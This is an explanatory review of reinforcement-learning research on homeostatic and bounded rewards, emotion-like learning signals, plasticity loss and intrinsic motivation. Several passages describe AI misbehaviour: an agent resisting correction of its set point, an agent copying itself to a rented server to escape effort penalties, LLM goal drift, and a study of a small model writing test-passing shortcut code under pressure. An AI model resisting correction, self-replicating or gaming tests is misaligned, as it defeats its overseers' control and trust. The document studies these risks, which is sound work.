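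To test robustness, the researchers fixed the fourth internal level at 20 from step 15,000 onward, so that no action could change it. That value had never appeared in the networks' input. The other three levels then moved well away from their set points in the monolithic agents, with no clear recovery, but stayed close to them in the modular agents. A likely reason is that the fourth learner now received zero reward whatever the agent did, so its values would have shrunk towards zero and stopped affecting the sum.

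Both agents learned from drive reduction, so the experiment compares two architectures. It doesn't test whether a homeostatic reward works better than a hand-written one. A designer could split hand-written rewards between learners in the same way.

Nor does it isolate the architecture completely, because the two agents' rewards differed. Dulberg and colleagues used the exponents $n=4$ and $m=2$. For one variable alone, this makes drive the squared deviation, so the four modules together reduce the sum of the squares. The monolithic agent's drive is the square root of the summed fourth powers, and under that formula a severe need suppresses the reward for all the others. A level fixed at 20 is 15 units from its set point. If the simulation applied the published formula unchanged, correcting a deviation of 1 in another level would then earn

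$$\sqrt{15^4 + 1^4} - \sqrt{15^4} \approx 0.002$$

Before the change, with the other levels at their set points, the same correction would have earned a reward of 1. The module responsible for that level would earn 1 in both cases. Much of the monolithic agent's failure could therefore come from one need it could not satisfy, which reduced the reward for everything else almost to zero. Training a monolithic agent on the sum of squared deviations would show how much of the advantage comes from using separate learners.

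In 2023, the same researchers published an extension in PNAS, *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*. They found that modular agents also coped better with environments that kept changing, and lost less of their ability to keep their levels stable as the number of needs grew. The second result fits the researchers' explanation of exploration, since more needs would take the agent to more places.

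### Targets and diminishing returns

Every need in these simulations has a level that counts as enough. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that AI systems in general should have such goals. A target gives an agent a reason to stop and limits how much it can gain from any action, which Pihlakas expects to weaken the incentive for extreme measures. For goals with no natural limit, such as money, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds less than the one before.

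The table below compares three ways of scoring an agent's holdings of two goods, A and B. The agent starts with 100 units to divide between them.

| Amounts of A and B | $A + B$ | $\ln(1+A) + \ln(1+B)$ | $-(A-50)^2 - (B-50)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 7.86 | 0 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 4.62 | −5,000 |
| 2,600 and 0 | 2,600 | 7.86 | −6,505,000 |

The linear sum is the same for an even split as for having no B at all, so a slight extra weight on A makes having only A the best option. If each unit of A counts 1.1 times as much, having only A scores 110 and the even split 105. The logarithm is *concave*, meaning that its curve flattens as the amount grows, so the sum of logarithms is much higher for the even split than for having only A. With the same extra weight on A, the best division is about 52 of A to 48 of B.

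But the last row shows that diminishing returns only increase the amount of A needed to make up for having no B. An agent with 2,600 units of A and no B would score as well as one with 50 of each. This is a concern if the agent becomes a stronger optimiser, because it can then obtain more A. With targets, no amount of A would be enough, because having no B lowers the score by 2,500 points and A can contribute zero at best. So the claim that no single goal can make up for neglecting the rest holds strictly for targets, but holds for logarithms only while the agent cannot obtain enough of one good.

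Neither kind of scoring gives any weight to something the designer left out, though a target can limit the damage. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty compete for resources, and the proxy counts only happiness. Taking the logarithm of happiness doesn't change the result, because the proxy is still highest when happiness is 4.25 and no beauty is left. With a target of 3.3, an agent that starts at 3 of each could raise happiness to 3.3 without reducing beauty, and the true value would rise from 6 to 6.3. With a target of 4.2, most of the loss would return, because the resources would then allow at most 0.7 of beauty.

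Many tasks mix limited and unlimited goals, such as eating and drinking while collecting gold. Pihlakas describes a proposal by Peter Vamplew and colleagues in which the agent first satisfies its safety goals up to a threshold and only then pursues performance. Pihlakas would instead let the penalty for a safety problem start small and grow steeply, so that the agent can give up a little safety for performance but not much. As with the overheating robot, the penalty must be able to exceed the task reward.

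### Extreme means to a modest end

Someone still has to choose the set point. An agent whose set point is 7 when its body needs 5 will settle two units too high, like the agent that overate tasty food. A maximiser would do worse because it would keep going, but the error can last as long as the agent does. The agent may also resist correction. Scored by squared deviation from the old set point, it would lose 4 points on every step after a move to 5, so if it could foresee the correction, it would have a reason to prevent it. Pihlakas has planned a benchmark in which some agents can change the objectives of others, to test whether the others accept the change.

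Uncertainty is harder to deal with. For an uncertain level $h$ and a target $h^*$, the expected squared deviation is

$$E[(h-h^*)^2] = (E[h]-h^*)^2 + \text{Var}(h)$$

An agent that hits its target on average can therefore still gain by reducing the variance. Suppose it has to keep 100 paperclips in a bin, and the variance of the count is 0.01. Recounting the clips, guarding the bin or walling it in could gain the agent up to 0.01. That gain is tiny, which is the strength of Pihlakas's argument, and almost any penalty for effort would outweigh it. But without such a penalty, the agent has no reason not to build the wall. A tolerance band, within which deviations carry no penalty, removes the incentive to correct small errors, but the agent can still gain by reducing the chance that the count leaves the band.

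Penalizing effort creates its own problem. Pihlakas argued for bounded goals in an essay, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, and one reader responded with a lazy version of the paperclip agent. Every thought and action carries a small penalty for this agent, so it doesn't build a wall. But it can rent a server and copy its own program there, leaving out the penalty. The copy then works tirelessly to protect the 100 paperclips, and the original gets its extra certainty with very little effort.

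Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is necessary for safety but was never meant to be sufficient. Pihlakas also disputed that such a helper has almost no downside for the original, because the original would be accountable for whatever the copy did, and an oversized wall might interfere with its other needs. Protecting the bin is also only a means to an end, so it should have diminishing returns like any other. A person who asks for 100 paperclips probably intends to take them away and use them, in which case the number in the bin doesn't have to stay at 100.

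These replies work if the original's goals cover the damage that the helper could do. If the wall harms something outside those goals, the original loses nothing, and accountability restrains only an agent that has something to lose. The copy in the example has the same bounded target as the original and differs only in that effort doesn't count against it. A limit on an agent's own actions is therefore a weak safeguard unless it also covers what the agent causes indirectly. Another of Pihlakas's planned benchmarks would let an agent create either well-behaved helpers or runaway optimisers, and test whether it learns to create only the well-behaved kind.

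### Trained agents on the benchmark maps

Pihlakas has already built eight main benchmarks for simpler abilities, such as keeping a food level near its target. The agent moves within an area of five by five squares. Three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each ran with three network designs. Pihlakas trained each combination 100 times from scratch, for about a million steps per run. The language model GPT-4o mini had one trial per benchmark, with one practice episode and one test. For comparison, one agent acted at random and another followed hand-written rules for *behaviour*, with no reward or learning involved. These are some of the average scores on maps that differed from the training maps:

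| Benchmark | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food level with a target | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water levels with targets | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold and silver to collect | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

When more food was always better, the best agents did about as well as the hand-written rules. When the food level had a target instead, they did hardly better than random movement after a million training steps. The task was solvable, as the hand-written rules show, and the agents could observe their own internal levels. Training and testing on the same map helped one design reach −72.91, still far from 8.20. A goal that describes the need more accurately can evidently be much harder to learn.

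The agents' scores look more like the result of starvation than of overeating. GPT-4o mini scored exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that, −185.50, with two. Some of the A2C agents got the same two scores on a different map. Agents that overate would have reached the food at different times on different maps, so their scores should have differed. Most trained agents also scored around −90 on another benchmark, which penalised hunger but not overeating. If the agents did starve, their difficulty was in learning to eat at all and had little to do with greed.

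Overconsumption is easier to see in the benchmark where food regrows more slowly when little is left. The random agent scored 9.04 there, compared with 4.67 for the best trained agent on new maps and 0.64 for the hand-written rules. Pihlakas explains that the random agent takes a while to find the food, so the food has time to spread across the map.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas mentions DQN experiments in which the agent performed notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%. The 5% may matter more for a system that runs for a long time.

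### Language models with two needs

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised February 2026) removed the map. On each step, a language model received a few numbers, such as its current food level, and replied with an amount to consume or harvest. It then received its rewards as text, and the whole history stayed in its context. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini in ten trials of 100 steps per task.

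| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a stock that regrows faster when more is left | GPT-4o mini took too little and often fell into a repeating cycle, while Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much |
| Keep one level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Keep two independent levels near their targets | Both models pushed one level far past its target or neglected one |
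| Divide up to 10 units per step between two goods with diminishing returns | Both models tended to put everything into one good |

Many of the failures began after a period of success. In one trial with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both close to the target of 100 for about 40 steps. It then consumed more and more of the second resource, and by step 96 that level was 232 above its target. In another trial, its consumption grew to 325 units at a time, and the second level ended almost 11,000 above its target. The model should have consumed nothing and waited. It kept the first level within about ten units of its target throughout, so it had not lost the ability to regulate.

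Claude 3.5 Haiku balanced the two goods reasonably well at the start of one trial, but from step 11 onwards it gave all 10 units at each step to the first good. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Under a logarithmic reward, the last 10 units added about 0.009, while giving them to the second good would have added about 0.063. An explicit hint that balance was beneficial improved performance, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into a single good from step 6.

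How often this happened is unclear, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published selected trials and raw logs without overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the study by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that failures start at different steps and that a model may favour the first good in one trial and the second in another, so an average over trials would look balanced. This is a good argument against averaging the curves, but the trials that went wrong could still be counted. The post does report that some trials succeeded to the end, and that a model that starts to fail usually doesn't recover.

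An advantage of the bare format is that the model doesn't have to navigate or interpret pictures. Its success with one level also suggests that it understands what a target is, so something about handling two goals over many steps must cause much of the trouble. But the format makes the task unusually monotonous, because the conversation contains only short strings of numbers. An agent with tools could write a few lines of code to compare each level with its target. Both models were also small and are now well behind the best systems, so the trials are weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail in a realistic job.

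The study also doesn't test bounded rewards as a way of training an agent, because the models saw their rewards as text and no reward changed their parameters. The results show that describing a bounded goal to a language model is not enough to make its behaviour bounded. Pihlakas and Kuriakose hypothesise that training with concave rewards would make balancing the best strategy, but this remains to be tested.

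*BioBlue* also suggests that the models may copy their own recent answers, in which case a run of slightly larger numbers makes a still larger one more likely, whatever the instructions require. The abstract of a later revision puts this explanation first but does not explain why the drift appears only with several goals.

Evidence from newer models makes the explanation more plausible. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports on language models that trade stocks in a simulation with an assigned goal, such as maximising profit. Recent models generally held to the goal better than older ones, but could still drift when they continued from the history of an agent that had already drifted, which in one test was GPT-4o mini. More explicit instructions helped some models but not others.

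A simple experiment could test this explanation against the others by showing the model only the current numbers, without the message history. Pihlakas and Kuriakose note that their tasks don't strictly require the history, since the current numbers are enough to choose well. The model could not then copy its earlier answers, so if it still pushed one level to extremes, something else would have to be the cause. Because both models could already keep a single level near its target, a second version could give each level its own copy of the model, much like the separate learners of Dulberg and colleagues.

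## Mood, stress and confidence as controls on learning

Splitting or combining rewards changes what an agent pursues, but an agent can also keep the same rewards and change how it learns from them. After a bad surprise, for example, it might revise its estimates faster, try more unfamiliar actions or take fewer risks. Mood and stress seem to have similar effects in people. According to Moerland and colleagues, researchers began giving reinforcement learning agents emotion signals in the late 1990s. The most natural use of this approach is to speed up slow relearning.

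### What affect could adjust

The step size $\alpha$ is also called the *learning rate*. With a rate of 0.1, an agent averages over roughly its last 10 outcomes, and with 0.01, over its last 100. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, explains that in a world that never changes, a good strategy is to let the rate fall as $1/t$, which gives every past outcome equal weight. But if a patch of food changes its yield after 1,000 visits, an agent on that schedule needs another 1,000 visits to move its estimate halfway to the new yield, while an agent with a fixed rate of 0.1 needs seven.

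Exploration can vary too. Many agents choose each action $a$ with a probability that depends on its estimated value $Q(a)$ and a *temperature* $\tau$:

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\tau}\right)$$

If two paths have values of 2 and 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time when the temperature $\tau$ is 1, 98% when it is 0.25 and only 56% when it is 4. Candia-Rivera proposes tying the temperature to the agent's internal condition and describes two opposite ways to do it. As its condition worsens, the agent can lower the temperature and keep to what it knows, or raise it and search more widely. There is biological support for both, so the designer still has to choose. An agent whose usual food source has run out needs to search, while an injured one may do better to avoid risks.

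The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the agent's time horizon. If a goal is about $n$ steps away, a suitable value is $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. Unlike the learning rate, the discount factor can change which behaviour is best. One reward that Booth and colleagues tested made it optimal never to drink at $\gamma = 0.5$, but worked well at 0.99. A stress signal that shortened the horizon could therefore worsen the behaviour of even a fully trained agent.

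In 2002, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain adjusts these settings through *neuromodulators*, chemicals that act across many brain areas. Doya built on evidence that dopamine neurons signal the difference between received and predicted reward. The table summarises the rest of the proposal and some later findings that OIST has reviewed.

| Setting | Doya's proposal | Later findings |
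|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Serotonin | Activating certain serotonin neurons helps animals wait for delayed rewards |
| Exploration | Noradrenaline | Short bursts seem to favour the best-known action, and steady activity seems to favour exploration |
| Learning rate | Acetylcholine | It helps learning from new sensory input, but a 2021 model gives serotonin a role in setting the learning rate |

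The findings on noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American usage) relate to Aston-Jones and Cohen's *adaptive gain theory*. The chemical comes from the locus coeruleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem. According to the theory, these cells fire in short bursts while a task is going well, which helps the animal respond to relevant events. When the task becomes less useful, they switch to a high steady rate, and the animal disengages and explores (*Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility*). This gives some biological support for searching more widely after failure, but less for raising the learning rate, which is a separate change.

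### Mood as a running record of surprises

Mood lasts longer than a single surprise and can affect how an animal learns from later outcomes. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) proposes that mood represents whether rewards in general are improving or getting worse. If rain makes every tree in a forest bear more fruit, an animal that updates its estimate for each tree separately will learn slowly. But if several pleasant surprises improve its mood, the next fruit will seem better than it is, and the animal will learn about the remaining trees faster.

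*Navigating Uncertainty* gives a version of the formula that Eldar and Niv developed for this idea. After each outcome, mood $m$ moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the latest surprise, which is the reward $r$ minus the expected value $Q$:

$$m \leftarrow \tanh\left(m + \eta\,[\,r - Q - m\,]\right)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps mood between −1 and 1. The agent then learns from a perceived reward of $r f^{m}$, where $r$ is the actual reward, $m$ is mood, and the constant $f$ sets how strongly mood affects the perceived reward. When $f$ is greater than 1, a good mood makes rewards seem larger and a bad mood makes them seem smaller.

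Suppose a tree used to yield 10 and now yields 12, and the learning rate is 0.1. Without mood, the first visit raises the estimate by 0.2. With $f = 1.2$ and a mood of 0.5, the fruit seems to be worth about 13.1, so the estimate rises by 0.31. If the mood never faded, it would keep inflating the perceived reward, and the estimate would eventually settle at 13.1 instead of 12. The effect is therefore useful only while expectations are catching up.

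There is good evidence for the first half of this account. Eldar and colleagues describe a gambling task in which happiness depended more on whether outcomes were better than expected than on total earnings. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants replicated the result. More recently, *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* found across several datasets that surprises affected momentary mood more than the expected value of a gamble did.

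Another experiment shows that mood can distort what people learn about rewards. Participants played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on an unrelated wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid out at similar rates to the first. Among people who had reported unstable moods, the winners later preferred the machines they had played after their win, and the losers preferred those they had played before their loss.

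When mood strongly affects how outcomes are perceived, it can also reinforce itself. In a bad mood, ordinary outcomes seem disappointing, and the disappointment lowers mood further until expectations fall to match the outcomes as perceived. If mood then recovers, ordinary outcomes seem better than expected, which can raise mood further. Eldar and colleagues suggest that such swings may contribute to bipolar disorder. In their model, the swings can continue even when the environment doesn't change.

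### A stress signal that raises the learning rate

*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (Tiwari, 2025) applies similar ideas to an artificial agent. The system calculates signals for stress, curiosity and confidence, and uses them to adjust the PPO algorithm while it runs. Tiwari also defines a "homeostatic deficit", which grows as the three signals move away from their set points. But training never adds this deficit to the reward, so the agent pursues the same reward as an ordinary PPO agent.

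Stress is a running average of bad surprises. Let $\delta_t$ be the usual prediction error, which is negative when things go worse than expected. Stress $\sigma_t$ and the learning rate $\alpha_t$ are then:

$$\sigma_t = (1-\eta)\,\sigma_{t-1} + \eta\,\max(0, -\delta_t)$$

$$\alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \lambda \tanh \sigma_t)$$

Tiwari set $\eta$ to 0.05, $\lambda$ to 5 and the base rate to 0.0003. A single error of −10 raises a calm agent's stress from 0 to 0.5 and its learning rate to 3.3 times the base rate. Without further bad surprises, stress halves about every 14 steps. Because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1, the learning rate can rise at most sixfold, to 0.0018.

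The curiosity signal measures how badly the agent predicts the effects of its actions. When its surroundings become predictable, the agent acts more randomly. The confidence signal, which controls caution, rises when the agent's value estimates are steady and reduces how far a single update can change the policy.

### The CartPole test

CartPole is a simple simulation in which an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 point for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays on the track. Tiwari trained agents for 500 episodes under normal conditions, then raised gravity from 9.8 to 30 and doubled the mass of the pole without signalling the change to the agent. The table shows averages over five runs with different random seeds.

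| Agent | Success | Episodes to recover |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.6% | Did not recover |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | 25.1% | "800+" |
| EILS | 76.5% | 45 |

The difference in success is large compared with the reported spread of about 4 to 6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with five seeds. The main problem is that the baseline's learning rate had decayed to 0.00001 by the time of the shift, one-thirtieth of the EILS base rate. The EILS agent would have had a far higher learning rate even without stress, and at full stress its rate was 180 times the baseline's. The experiment shows that an agent that has almost stopped learning can't adapt, but this would be true whatever had lowered its learning rate.

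An agent with a constant learning rate would be a fairer comparison. Tiwari reports that a version of EILS with the stress control switched off also failed. That version could be such an agent, but the paper gives no numbers for it and doesn't say whether its base rate stayed constant. A constant rate of 0.0018 would be even more informative, because the EILS agent itself learned at an almost constant rate after the initial rise. Its stress never fell back after the shift but stabilised at about 4, where the formula keeps the rate within 0.1% of its maximum.

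It would also help to compare EILS with an agent that starts from scratch when gravity changes. Tiwari notes that agents often solve ordinary CartPole within 200 episodes. If the heavier version is about as hard, a fresh agent would have had time to learn it in the 500 episodes that remained. EILS would still have an advantage if it really recovered in 45 episodes, but only in speed.

Some of the reported details are also inconsistent. Only 500 episodes followed the shift, so nobody could have observed a recovery time of more than 800 episodes. Tiwari describes the learning rate doubling after stress passed 0.8, but the formula gives a 4.3-fold increase at that level. In a separate maze test, EILS reached the goal in 88.7% of cases, compared with 12.4% for PPO. Tiwari attributes this partly to the agent becoming less random in areas it has learned, but the formula makes it more random there.

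The reward for keeping the pole up was correct both before and after the change, so the test measures only relearning. Tiwari also describes a task in which a red key earns 10 points and a blue key costs 1, until the two values swap, but reports no result for it. A good result would show that the agent can adapt to a changed reward, but not that it can cope with a wrong one.

### Simpler ways to keep an agent adaptable

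The CartPole baseline stopped adapting because a schedule had lowered its learning rate. Neural networks can also become worse at learning when the rate stays the same, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms: some neurons stop responding to any input, the network's weights grow too large, or its internal features become too alike. These don't always occur together, and according to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown.

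The effect can be strong enough that earlier training does more harm than good. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained PPO agents over repeated rounds of changing conditions. Under two of the three kinds of change, agents that kept their networks did worse than agents whose networks were fully reset each round. Under the third, earlier training gave some benefit, but agents that kept their networks still generalised worse than those that were reset. A full reset is simple, and it can also work better than continued training.

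Less drastic remedies replace only the neurons that contribute little, keep the weights close to their starting values, or rescale the signals inside the network. The choice of remedy matters because a higher learning rate can't fix every fault. If a neuron outputs zero for every input, the usual training signal for its incoming weights is also zero, so the resulting update is zero even at six times the learning rate.

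A higher learning rate is more useful when the weights have grown. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) studies the *effective learning rate*, which accounts for the size of the weights. For the common training method Adam, it is roughly the nominal rate divided by the overall size of the weights. If the weights triple in size during training, the network learns as if its nominal rate were a third as high.

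Lyle and colleagues keep the weights at their original size and sometimes raise the learning rate again, either on a fixed schedule or when a statistical test called CUSUM detects a change. CUSUM adds up deviations from the normal level of error until the total passes a threshold. This resembles accumulating stress, but needs no theory of emotion. They report better generalisation in several settings, including reinforcement learning, but found that the higher learning rate has to be temporary because a network needs small steps to make fine adjustments. EILS does not guarantee that the increase is temporary, since its stress level stayed high after the agent had recovered.

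A sudden change, such as tripling gravity between two episodes, may also make special controls look more necessary than they usually are. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when conditions change gradually, and noted that existing research assumes abrupt changes.

None of this work used Tiwari's CartPole test, so it can't show whether a constant rate, a reset or CUSUM would recover in 45 episodes, but it does show that simpler methods act on the same problem. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, report the common criticism that emotional modules may add complexity without improving task performance. A comparison with the simpler methods would be the obvious way to answer that criticism, but it would need more than five seeds because reinforcement learning results vary widely. *Loss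 of plasticity in deep continual learning* points out that an agent's ability to learn is also hard to separate from its ability to collect useful data.

Some agents can adapt while their weights stay fixed, as the agents with a memory did in Yoshida's experiment when they found food that had moved. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey more powerful systems of this kind, which adapt by reading their own recent history. A higher learning rate does not help such an agent, which has to work out which of its past experiences still apply. An old record of where the food was can mislead it after a move and become useful again if the food returns. Run and Ding recommend measuring recovery after a change directly, because a good average score can hide a failure to adapt.

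### Emotional pressure on language models

A language model's weights are usually fixed during use, but emotional wording in a prompt might still change its behaviour. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) tested this by giving a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 four impossible programming tasks, such as finding the exact sum of any list in a fixed amount of time. The model could admit that the task was impossible or write code that worked only on the test cases it could see. After its first attempt, it received one of eight follow-up messages with different emotional tones. Usman ran 20 conversations for each message.

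| Message | Conversations with shortcut wording | Conversations with honest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Shame | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Threat | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Urgency | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Pressure | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The pressure message stands out, but it also told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Usman concludes that explicit permission had more effect than stress in general, and the result for shame supports this. The counts also depend on a keyword search. The pressure message contains two of the phrases counted as signs of a shortcut, and the calm message contains two counted as signs of honesty, so the model could have changed its score just by repeating the message. A more direct measure is how often the code passed all the visible tests but failed some hidden ones, which happened in 3 of 20 conversations under pressure and none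 under calm.

Usman then tried to change the model's internal state directly. Usman subtracted the model's average internal activity after the calm messages from its average after the pressure messages, then added or subtracted this difference while the model chose between an honest option and a shortcut. In a larger model with 2 billion parameters, adding the difference raised the probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 44.8%. The effects were reversed in the smaller model, where adding it lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8% and subtracting it raised the probability to 27.2%.

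This is weak evidence that an emotion-like state causes reward hacking, because the test used only four prompts and the two models gave opposite results. The pressure message combined emotion with permission to take a shortcut, so the direction may represent the permission more than any emotion. The size of the internal change was also a poor guide, since in the smaller model urgency produced the largest change of all the messages and pressure the smallest.

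### Noise, good news and wrong rewards

For agents that do keep learning, the main practical difficulty is telling a real change from bad luck. Tiwari acknowledges that an overly sensitive stress signal could mistake noise for change. Suppose a feeder gives a meal worth 1 point on half of all attempts, and an agent correctly predicts an average of half a point per attempt. Every failure is an error of −0.5, so under the formula stress averages 0.25 and the learning rate stays at about 2.2 times its base value, although there is nothing new to learn. If the designer makes each meal worth 10 points, the rate stays at about 5.9 times its base value for the same feeder.

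Yu and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain distinguishes *expected* uncertainty, such as the known unreliability of this feeder, from *unexpected* uncertainty, which suggests that the situation has changed. They linked the first to acetylcholine and the second to noradrenaline. An artificial stress signal could make a similar distinction by comparing recent errors with their usual size. It would still make mistakes, because a feeder that works normally has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real change.

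Stress also depends only on negative errors, so it wouldn't have helped Balloch's agents discover that the lava had become safe. Mood responds to positive errors as well, but agents that kept avoiding the lava wouldn't have had any without first having a reason to explore.

All these signals can look normal even when the reward is wrong. The agent that stands at the water and drinks forever receives 0.3 points on every step, as it predicts. Its stress is zero and its value estimates don't change, so EILS would give it full confidence and restrict further changes to its policy. If the designer later corrected the reward so that standing there earned nothing, each step would at first produce an error of about −0.3. Stress would then build up, and the learning rate could rise to about 2.5 times its base value. The agent might well relearn faster as a result, but only after someone had noticed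 that it wasn't eating and the reward had been corrected.

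## Curiosity and control as rewards in open-ended settings

Stress, mood and confidence adjust how an agent learns from a reward that already exists. In an open-ended setting, where nobody can list the tasks in advance, it may be impossible to write that reward. A reward of one point per meal gives an agent no reason to find out what is behind a locked door. If the food is behind that door, the agent receives zero on every step until it gets through by luck, and those zeros don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

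*Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Learning in Autonomous Robots* (Santucci, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the same difficulty for robots. A robot in a realistic environment will face situations its designers didn't know about, so it has to build skills before anyone knows which tasks they will serve. A general-purpose intrinsic reward is the alternative to writing a separate reward for each skill, which would take a great deal of knowledge about the domain.

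### Four rewards that require no task

Belikov (2026) compares the main candidates in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. In the table, the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$, and $f$ is its learned model for predicting $s'$. Belikov says only that novelty falls as the number of visits rises, so the table uses the novelty formula from *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025). In that formula, $p(s')$ is the share of past steps that the agent spent in $s'$, with a small allowance for states it has never visited.

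| Reward | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | $\lVert s' - f(s,a)\rVert$ | A door swings further than the agent predicted |
| Novelty | $-\log p(s')$ | The agent enters a room it has rarely visited |
| Learning progress | $\lVert s' - f_{\text{old}}(s,a)\rVert - \lVert s' - f_{\text{new}}(s,a)\rVert$ | After one push, the agent predicts the door better |
| Empowerment | $\max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A;S' \mid s)$ | The agent stands at a junction with four open paths |

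Learning progress compares the model's error before and after an update. *Information gain*, a related measure, is how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs, for example about where each action leads.

Empowerment is the maximum information that the agent's action can carry about the next state. The information $I$ is a difference between two amounts of uncertainty:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

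The first term is high when many next states are possible. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, so it is zero if every action has a predictable result. An agent in the middle of an open grid can reach four different squares and has an empowerment of 2 bits. In a corner, two of its four moves hit a wall and leave it where it is, so it has three distinct outcomes and an empowerment of about 1.58 bits. Empowerment is zero on ice so slippery that every move ends in a random square.

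An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss control that it has. Suppose it presses one of two buttons, then presses again, and a light comes on only if the two presses differed. The first press changes nothing visible, and the effect of the second depends on the first. An agent without memory therefore measures zero empowerment at both steps, even though the two presses together give it 1 bit.

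### How each reward goes wrong

Researchers call the best-known failure the *noisy-television problem*. If a screen shows either 0 or 10 at random on each step, the best possible prediction is 5, and the error is 5 every time. An unfamiliar door may also produce an error of 5 at first, but the error shrinks as the agent learns how the door moves. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore ends up at the screen. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which Burda and colleagues gave curious agents a noisy television and an action that changed the channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still found the task reward.

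Belikov describes a fairly easy workaround, which is to train a second model to predict the agent's action from the states before and after it. To do this, the model has to represent the things the agent can affect, but it can leave out the rest. If the agent computes novelty or prediction error from that representation, random pixels mostly don't affect the result.

An agent rewarded for learning progress avoids the screen without such help, because its predictions of random numbers stop improving. An agent rewarded for information gain can still get stuck if the reward measures knowledge about the current state. Each throw of a fair die provides $\ln 6$, or about 1.8, nats of information about which side is up, even if the agent already knows the odds.

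A novelty seeker has a different weakness. Its reward doesn't depend on whether a square is useful, so the more often it eats, the stronger its incentive to go elsewhere. If an agent on the food-and-water grid has spent half its life on the food square and 1% of it in an empty corner, its reward is now 0.69 for visiting the food square and 4.6 for visiting the corner.

Empowerment is highest in places with many controllable options, whether or not the options matter. In one of Belikov's examples, a robot can write any of 26 letters in a notebook on each step, so its actions carry up to 4.7 bits, more than twice as much as moving about in the middle of the grid. The robot earns the highest reward by filling the notebook with random letters. Two agents that can exchange messages can fall into a similar trap, since each gains control by sending arbitrary symbols that the other answers predictably.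 Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and argues that it affects all information-based rewards.

### Making the traps too expensive

Belikov doubts that a better formula can remove these traps, and proposes changing the environment. People enjoy video games, but even those with an addiction eventually have to stop and eat. In the proposed world, every action uses energy, and an agent with energy $e$ that chooses movement $a$ actually performs

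$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise. As energy falls, $m(e)$ shrinks and $\sigma(e)$ grows, so the agent moves more weakly and less predictably. Its actions then carry less information about what happens next, so its empowerment falls. Food restores energy but earns no reward of its own, and energy has no set point. An agent that seeks empowerment should still learn to find food, because it needs energy to stay in control.

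Belikov proposes a research agenda and reports no results. The planned test uses a predator–prey world that could include a controllable toy, a noisy television or a communication channel. Belikov would also switch off the effect of energy on movement, since a predator might chase prey simply because prey is interesting to follow.

The argument is plausible for empowerment but has two gaps. An agent can eat and then return to its toy, so scarcity may only interrupt the camping. The same design could also backfire for an agent that seeks prediction error. Low energy makes its movements noisy, and the noise earns it reward, so it might have a reason to stay hungry. The designer would have to discourage low energy in some other way, for example by letting the agent die.

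### People in a random region

People are apparently drawn to the noisy television too, so human curiosity may not offer a way round it. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), participants moved through a network of 61 images by choosing one of three disks below each image. Three images were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to reach a goal five times. Two of the goals were almost unreachable, so in practice everyone kept finding the third, whose value differed between participants.

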